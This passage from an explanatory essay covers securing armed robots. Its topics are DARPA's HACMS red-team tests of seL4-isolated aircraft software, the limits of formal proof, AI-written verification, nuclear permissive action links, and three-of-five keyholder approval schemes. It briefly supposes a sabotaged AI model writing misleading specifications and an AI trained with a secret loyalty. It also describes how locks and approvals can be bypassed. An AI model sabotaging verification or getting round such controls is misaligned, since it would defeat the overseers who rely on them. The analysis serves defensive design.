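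An intruder with root access to that Linux would control only the simulated computer, not the real one. If the Wi-Fi setup program in Unitree's robots had run in its own compartment, the UniPwn flaw might have let attackers take over the Wi-Fi connection without also giving them control of the robot's legs.

Much of the aircraft software had no complete proof. The researchers rewrote important parts in Ivory, a restricted programming language that rules out some common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a list into neighbouring memory. The hardware of the Little Bird's flight computer required VxWorks, a commercial operating system without seL4's proofs. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues accept this in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world, but an attacker who got past the mission computer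 would have met a weaker defence.

### What the red team could and could not do

The first redesigned quadcopter was ready after 16 months. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but it could not break in by radio. Its members came from the research firm Draper and the security testing firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016). The new software did slightly less than the old, since only about 80% of the GPS route-following worked. But it gave attackers fewer ways in, because it dropped any message that lacked valid credentials.

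In the second phase, the researchers gave the red team root access to the Linux compartment, as if the team had already taken over the camera software. In another six weeks, the team did not escape from the compartment or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked the quadcopter's software from within during flight. The camera application stopped working, but the quadcopter flew on normally.

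The last demonstration took place in Arizona in February 2017. Rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the Little Bird's mission computer during a flight with a safety pilot on board. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Separating the components could not have solved every problem with the Little Bird's camera, because the camera is sometimes supposed to steer the helicopter. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can lock on to a place on the ground, which the helicopter then circles. The researchers therefore added a geofence, a separate program that keeps the aircraft inside an approved area. They proved that the geofence met its specification, and seL4 protected it from tampering. False data from the camera might still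 have sent the helicopter to the wrong place inside that area.

These tests are much better evidence than a manufacturer's assurance, because the red team started with the source code and root access, an advantage few real attackers have. But only one red team took part, and a hostile state could spend years on an attack instead of six weeks. The published accounts also come mostly from DARPA and the teams it paid. The tests left out radio jamming. No software can prevent jamming, so Cofer and colleagues could only specify what the aircraft should do when it lost contact.

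### From a sentence to a proof

Suppose the developers want to guarantee that the camera software cannot write to the flight controls. They first draw the mission computer as a set of components, with arrows for the permitted messages. Let *L* be the Linux compartment with the camera software, *K* the component that holds the keys, and *F* the driver that passes commands to the flight computer. Arrows run from *L* to *K*, so that pictures can reach the ground station, and from *K* to *F*, but not from *L* to *F*.

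The next step is to turn the drawing into a policy *P*, a list of who may do what to whom. The sentence about the camera becomes a precise statement:

(*L*, write, *F*) ∉ *P*.

A policy on paper does not restrain anybody, so the rest of the argument has to show that the running computer obeys it.

1. **Integrity.** Let *s* be the contents of the computer's memory before *L* does something, and *s*′ the contents afterwards. For every memory location *x* that *P* does not allow *L* to change, *s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*). All of *F*'s memory falls under this rule.
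2. **No new powers.** If the capabilities in state *s* stay within *P*, so do those in *s*′. They stay within *P* at the start, because the developers proved that the set-up program creates the right ones. Each step preserves this, so by induction it remains true however long the aircraft flies.
3. **The code matches the model.** The first two results concern an abstract description of seL4. A further proof shows that everything the C code can do is something the description allows, and another shows the same for the compiled program: behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(description). A rule that holds for everything the description allows therefore holds for the program on the chip.

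Step 3 also defends against Ken Thompson's compiler attack, but only for the kernel. If a tampered compiler had added a backdoor to seL4, the binary would do something the C code does not, and the proof would fail.

*L* can still send *K* a message that *K* might wrongly pass on as a command. The kernel's proofs limit what *K* can reach, but the developers have to check separately that *K* forwards only genuine commands. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* assumes that *K*'s cryptography is correct. With this design, the developers have to trust only one small component instead of a complete Linux system.

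A tool called CAmkES generated the code that connects the components, along with a proof that this code follows the drawing, so Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, could do most of the work on the Little Bird. However, Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tool that assembled the final software for both aircraft had not itself been proved correct.

### Hardware, specifications and authorised users

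A proof about software relies on a mathematical model of the hardware, so its conclusion may be false if the real chip behaves differently. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, listed three gaps: nobody had verified how the kernel starts up, the proofs treated some of the memory hardware only in outline, and they did not rule out timing channels. A timing channel lets one program work out a secret, such as part of a key, from how long another program takes.

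Software with a correctness proof can still have errors in its unverified parts or in the assumptions behind the proof. Fisher and colleagues describe how the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, but these were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no mistakes in the part the proof covered.

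The specification can be wrong too. For example, it might allow a robot to fire only after receiving a signed command, but not require the command to be recent. Software that met this specification could fire an hour late, at whoever was then in front of the robot. A tester might notice the flaw by accident, but a proof checker would not detect it, because it only checks the software against the specification.

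HACMS did not try to stop authorised people from giving harmful orders. Cofer and colleagues assumed that a legitimate user could order anything, including a crash, and they saw no straightforward remedy if someone stole that user's identity. They did use formal methods to check that the protocol enforced limits on what each user could do. For example, when several ground stations share a Little Bird, one may be allowed to point the camera but not to change the route. Proving the code around an AI model correct would not show what the model had learned.

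### Physical tampering

The researchers assumed that the hardware was sound, and the test rules for the first redesigned quadcopter excluded attacks that required touching it. That makes sense for an aircraft in flight, but less sense for a ground robot that a suspect or an enemy can seize.

The 2017 flight partly tested protection against people with physical access. DARPA wanted to know whether a disloyal maintenance worker, or a supplier who sold a camera containing malicious software, could make the Little Bird leave its zone, and neither could. The Little Bird used its USB port to store flight data, so plugging in a USB stick was a normal part of maintenance and could hide an attack, much as routine file transfers hid Edward Snowden's copying.

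But in these scenarios the insider attacked through the helicopter's software. A technician who can replace all the software on the mission computer could install a different kernel, and the proofs would not apply to it. Someone with the right equipment might also read the keys from a chip or connect directly to the motors. Secure boot and tamper-resistant chips protect against some of these attacks, and inspections or seals on the case can reveal others.

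### The falling cost of proof

Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine improving its tools, bringing the verification effort to about 20 person-years. The proof was 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of the kernel.

Heiser (2020), one of seL4's creators, estimated that seL4 cost about $400 per line of code, compared with $100–150 for an ordinary research kernel and $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial high-security kernel. At $400 per line, 10,000 lines cost $4 million. An air force could afford that, but few makers of police robots could, especially since changing the software means repairing the proof.

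AI has quickly changed how software is proved correct. Galois, a company on the HACMS team, found earlier that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert as its "project manager" (Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem produced in a few weeks.

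The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. These tests can't try every input, since even a 16-byte file has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible contents. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of the tests into claims about every input under 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs. Each proof shows that the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, the Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

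A separate program called Rocq checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read its 180 million lines or trust Claude's reasoning. This helps if an insider might have tampered with the AI, because a sabotaged model could not get a false proof past a sound checker, although it could still write a misleading specification.

The new proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's do. A library that never crashes can still decode a map wrongly. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, whereas a robot's software usually does many things at once. They do not cover faulty hardware or code that a program loads when it starts. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors, so a robot with an ARM chip would need new proofs.

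The small teaching operating system xv6 is a closer comparison with seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify the xv6 kernel down to the compiled bytes.

| Verified software | Size | Lines of proof | What the main proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 10,000 lines of code | 480,000 | The kernel does what its specification says |
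| xv6 kernel | 6,657 lines of code | About 1.6 million | A precise statement about the kernel and a program running on it |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs | About 180 million | The test programs do not crash under the stated conditions |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines of proof for each line of code, five times as many as the seL4 proof. The length matters less when AI writes the proof and a computer checks it. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model the proof relied on, so the proof's assumptions needed checking too.

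Other researchers are working on those assumptions. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor design follows the rules its software relies on, with AI agents writing most of the proof. The proof cannot show that a factory built the chip as designed. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 processor. This proof starts from the compiled program, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct.

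People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications and models has become the bottleneck. Their employer sells this expertise, but the processor project supports their claim. Its researchers let the agents change intermediate steps freely, while requiring human approval for changes to the agreed specification. A police robot manufacturer could sensibly start with a geofence, the program that checks updates, or the component that holds the keys, because these are small, seldom change and have fairly clear purposes.

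### Successor programmes and use in the field

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, which built tools for designing security into a system from the start. When engineers changed a design, the tools updated the evidence for its safety. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software developers produce proofs and maintain them as the code changes. That would matter for robots that receive frequent updates, because a proof covers only the version of the software it was written for.

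During HACMS, researchers studied how to use the technology in small tactical ground robots, self-driving military trucks, satellites and networked weapons, and some of these studies included a working demonstration on part of the system. DARPA (2025) says the tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government, defence companies and commercial industry have adopted them. It is harder to tell how many vehicles in service rely on them, because a company can adopt a tool without putting verified software in its products.

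The clearest recent example is a mission computer for small uncrewed aircraft made by Collins Aerospace, the successor to the company that led the HACMS air team. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes running seL4 on this computer and on an open test version that uses ArduPilot flight software. The computer is meant to handle several levels of classified data, so isolating its compartments protects secrets as well as the controls.

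Processor choice is also becoming less of an obstacle. In 2018 the complete chain of seL4 proofs was up to date only for ARMv7, an older 32-bit design. OpenNET has since reported a security verification of the kernel for 64-bit ARM chips, which many newer robots use. A force told that a robot "runs seL4" should still ask which version and chip the proofs cover, and which of the robot's programs share a compartment. If the camera, the radio and the weapon controls all run inside the same Linux compartment, seL4 does not separate them from each other.

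## Locks and shared authority on nuclear weapons

DARPA's researchers assumed that a legitimate user of the Little Bird could order anything, even a crash. Governments cannot accept that risk with nuclear weapons, because a few disloyal or panicking custodians could kill millions of people. The United States has therefore spent more than 60 years building weapons that the soldiers guarding them cannot use on their own. Much about the locks is still secret, but the principles are known from declassified documents and the recollections of people who worked on them.

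### Permissive action links

In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. Members of a congressional committee toured the bases in 1960 and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs loaded. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, recalled that a single young American sentry with a rifle was guarding the aircraft. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO.

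A permissive action link is a coded switch built into the weapon. Until someone enters the right code, it interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm itself. Public accounts describe roughly this procedure:

1. The unit that stores the weapon does not have its code. A higher headquarters keeps the code in a safe that nobody there can open alone.
2. If the president authorises the weapon's use, the headquarters sends the order and the code. Two people in the unit check that the order is authentic.
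3. They enter the code, which unlocks the weapon but does not fire it.
4. After too many wrong codes, later types of lock stop accepting any code at all.
5. Some weapons disable themselves if they detect tampering, by damaging essential parts without a nuclear explosion. Custodians can also disable weapons deliberately if an enemy is about to overrun the base.

The limit on attempts matters because the codes are short. An early type of lock used four digits, so a thief who needed ten seconds per attempt could have tried all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock allows, say, ten attempts, the thief's chance of guessing it falls to one in 100,000.

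A robot's weapon could have a similar lock, but limiting attempts would be risky if the robot accepted codes by radio, because an enemy could send wrong codes until the weapon locked itself. Digital signatures avoid this problem. Nobody can guess one in a practical time, so the robot can ignore false ones instead of locking. The feature that disables a weapon after tampering is easier to copy. A chip beside the trigger circuit could erase its keys when someone opens the case, although a careless repair would also disable the weapon.

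The two-person rule guards against misuse that a code cannot prevent. Under the American version, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, the two key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. Five launch centres are linked, and normally two of them must send the command before the missiles launch.

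A second approval button on an operator's tablet would add little protection, because the operator could press both buttons. The officer giving the second approval needs a separate device and login, and a view of the same video.

### Fears of being unable to fire

Many officers disliked the locks because a lock could break, or a code might not arrive if an attack had destroyed the headquarters or its radio links. President Eisenhower had dealt with the danger of lost communications by secretly giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. This kept the weapons usable but meant that more people could start a nuclear war.

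Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO, and other forces were slow to adopt similar controls. Until the 1990s, crews of American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside. Crew members had to cooperate to launch, but if they agreed to do it, no lock controlled from shore could stop them.

The best-known story of resistance to the locks concerns the Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking codes set to eight zeros until 1977, and that crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that the dials still showed them. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Neither account settles the matter, since Blair had first-hand experience and the Air Force had access to the records but also a reputation to protect. The story is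 plausible because people often bypass a control they regard as an obstacle. For example, the contractor who published CISA's keys had switched off GitHub's protection against publishing keys.

Britain relied on trust for much longer. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended American-style locks. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that senior officers might defy their orders. The Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, and the BBC reported in 2007 that it had armed them with a cylindrical key like one for a bicycle lock. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from shore, though several crew members must take part.

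There is no public record of an unauthorised nuclear attack by either country, so experience does not show how much safety the locks added. Britain had few weapons and chose their custodians carefully. Relying on trust is riskier for robots that thousands of police officers, technicians and contractors can reach.

### Separate approvals for a robot

Unlocking a nuclear weapon, choosing its target and ordering its launch are separate acts. An armed robot also needs separate approvals for firing, updating software and changing operating limits, because these happen at very different speeds.

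| Act | Who has to agree | Time available | If they cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons release | The operator and a second officer, under a commander's permit for that mission | Seconds | The weapon stays locked, but the robot can still drive and film |
| Software update | The manufacturer and the force, after testing | Days | The robot keeps its present version |
| Change to operating limits | Any three of five keyholders | Hours | The existing limits remain |

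The operating limits might specify where the robot may arm its weapon, how long an authorisation lasts and which commanders may give one.

These approvals are only as strong as the easiest way to bypass them. If an ordinary update could change the limits, the two parties who sign updates could do what is supposed to require three keyholders. The weapon's own controller should therefore store the limits and run the program that checks them, and any change to that program should also require approval from three of the five keyholders.

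Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening one. If any one of the five keyholders can lock the weapons, the force can react quickly to a theft. But a disloyal keyholder could also disarm the robots during an attack. An army might therefore require two people to lock the whole fleet, while a police force could probably accept the risk of letting one person do it.

### How three of five keyholders agree

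The scheme can use ordinary digital signatures:

1. Each keyholder generates a key pair in a hardware device. The robot's weapon controller stores the five public keys.
2. The person who wants a change writes it as one exact message, with the robot's number, the new limit, an expiry time and a serial number that nobody has used before.
3. Each keyholder reads the message on their own device and either signs it or refuses.
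4. The controller accepts the change if it has valid signatures from three different keys, the message has not expired and the serial number is new.

Another method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, splits a single secret into five shares. Let the secret be *S* and choose random numbers *a* and *b*. Keyholder number *x* receives

*f*(*x*) = *S* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*),

where *p* is a prime number and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three shares reveal *S*, but two shares leave every value of *S* equally likely. With *S* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *p* = 11, the first three shares are 1, 10 and 1. Their holders can calculate 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, which is 7 modulo 11. A real system would use a prime hundreds of digits long.

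Shamir's method works well for storing a backup key. For approvals, separate signatures are usually better because they record who agreed. With a split secret, a computer normally has to combine the shares, and an intruder on that computer could copy the whole secret.

Suppose that each keyholder has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, by bribery, threats or a stolen device. If any one of the five can act alone, the chance that at least one corrupted keyholder could do so is

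1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If three must agree, the chance is

10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.001%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. The same formula gives the chance that too few keyholders are available. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, three or more are unreachable about 0.9% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupted | Chance that too few are reachable |
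|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise on these figures. If all five were required, two-fifths of the time nobody could change the robots' limits, and staff would soon look for a way around the rule.

The calculation depends on the keyholders being independent. Suppose all five work for the same police chief, who also has a 1% chance of being corrupted and can make them sign. The chance of failure rises to just over 1%, about 1,000 times higher than before, and is equally high if the chief can command only three of them. If the chief can command two, a corrupted chief still needs one of the other three, and the chance falls to about 0.03%. No superior should therefore have authority over three or more keyholders. Their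 equipment should be independent too, since one flaw could compromise all five if they use the same model of signing device, and a single network failure could cut off everyone in the same building.

### Unlawful orders from the right person

A lock can stop unauthorised people from using a weapon, but it offers no protection against an unlawful order from someone with authority to use it. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the officers in a launch centre check whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

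James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders during President Nixon's last days in office to check any unusual order with him. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to block one. Such informal arrangements work only if the people who receive an order are willing to hesitate before carrying it out.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and a nuclear launch needs several people, any of whom might refuse. An armed robot may need only one operator, or none. A commander with genuine credentials could then use robots to fire on a peaceful crowd, even if no insider had trained a secret loyalty into their AI model.

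According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum on military AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 makes commanders at every level personally accountable for meeting its obligations, which include not enabling unauthorised surveillance. This may deter commanders who expect to be investigated, but probably not those who are seizing power and expect to control the investigators.

### Spreading keys, barring missions and keeping records

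One way to restrain a commander is to give keys to people outside the chain of command. For a police robot, the five keyholders could be the police chief, a judge, the state prosecutor, a civilian oversight board and a neighbouring force. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 2018. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify that the president's order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. But both officials answer to the president, who appoints them and can dismiss them.

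Speed is the main objection to outside keyholders. If each of the five independently has a 70% chance of answering within a minute, at least three will answer in time for about 84% of requests, so roughly one request in six would be approved too late. That rules out asking them about each shot, but not about a new operating area that a force has days to plan. Approving limits in advance also helps with secrecy, since a judge can decide whether a robot may carry a weapon in a district without knowing which house the police will raid. An enemy might still try to kill or cut off three keyholders to freeze an army's limits, so the keyholders' names should be secret and the army should be able to fight within the limits already approved.

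Software can also bar some missions. For example, it could prevent an army's robots from arming anywhere in their own country unless three of the five keyholders lifted the restriction. This would directly obstruct a coup, but it could also help an invader. An enemy might send false satellite signals to make the robots register their location as home territory, or shelter in a zone where it knew they would not fire. A robot that cannot determine its location should probably keep its weapon locked unless its crew has planned for that situation. A ban on attacking civilians would be much harder to enforce than one based on location, because a simple safety program cannot tell a hostage from a gunman.

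Tamper-evident records slow the robot down least. The controller can add each authorisation and its signers' names to a hash-linked log, and an outside inspector can hold the log's latest fingerprint. An enemy who captured the records could learn tactics from them, but encryption can reduce this danger, and the inspector can wait until an operation ends before reading them. The records cannot stop a shot, and their value depends on whether someone independent reads them and can punish any abuses found.

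Police forces are well placed to use all three. They rarely need an armed robot, seldom face an enemy who can jam their communications, and can ask a court to hold a key. An army at war has stronger reasons to object to outside keyholders, but those reasons do not justify letting one general remove every limit on a fleet of robots.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The closest American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version is probably still in force in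 late 2026.

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* was meant to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers more broadly to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an attacker who corrupts a robot's data without taking control of it. Its definition of failure includes cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

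Besides anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, the Department of Defense requires repeated cyber testing and procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The military must also monitor whether later changes to the weapon or its surroundings call for more tests of its resistance to interference. Before fielding, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A thief with the update-signing key could also exploit this ability to reprogram the weapon quickly.

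A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon must therefore limit any autonomous weapons it fields in both time and geography, and notes that the geographic limit was new. These limits resemble the barred missions described above, except that the commander sets them. They restrain a faulty or hijacked robot but not a commander who intends to do wrong.

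The directive does not require a permissive action link, a two-person rule for firing or a vote among keyholders. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three before fielding, but they approve a type of weapon, not each use of it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. Most remotely operated robots are presumably exempt too, although the design and testing rules apply to any that are armed.

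The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate requirement for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the waiver and noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop for its article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders have little chance of checking which weapons have been reviewed.

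Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defence bill, that the Pentagon must now notify Congress's defence committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason and expected duration, though a secret annex is allowed. The Pentagon must also brief the committees on any change to the directive and report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the notification rule does not require an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. This could allow an urgent exception to become permanent without being noticed.

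The order for a new Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons emphasises weapons that respect the chain of command. This is a sensible defence against hackers and disloyal suppliers, but it does not protect against the person at the top of the chain. Vincent (2026) reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that a senator has asked what protections the new version will contain.

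Two drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would put more of the policy into law. The House draft would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop each use of force. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a stricter Senate draft that would require fail-safes that allow manual control, a way for people to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. The Senate draft would also forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

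Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*. Even a strict law would need people to enforce it. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, by two-thirds, Liang reports. The Senate draft would rely on DOT&E to check that the weapons work against a determined enemy.

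### Rules for police robots

American police have no comparable national rule for armed ground robots. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it. State laws vary. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones. Since 2022, California has required a city council or similar body to approve a public policy before local police use certain military equipment, including drones and remotely controlled ground vehicles. Police must also report each year on how they used the equipment.

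California's law spreads authority across institutions, because elected officials decide what the police may own and do. It worked in San Francisco, where public opposition led the supervisors to reverse their approval of lethal robots. But the law regulates policies and purchases, and does not require a lock to enforce the policy during a siege. Under San Francisco's abandoned plan, any one of three senior officers could have authorised a robot to kill.

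A city that allows armed robots could program its written policy into the weapon's controller as operating limits. If the policy requires a senior officer's approval, the weapon would stay locked until that officer and a second person signed. The council could hold one of the five keys needed to change the limits, and an inspector could check the log after every use. This requires a manufacturer willing to build the controller and a police chief willing to give up sole control, but no new cryptography.
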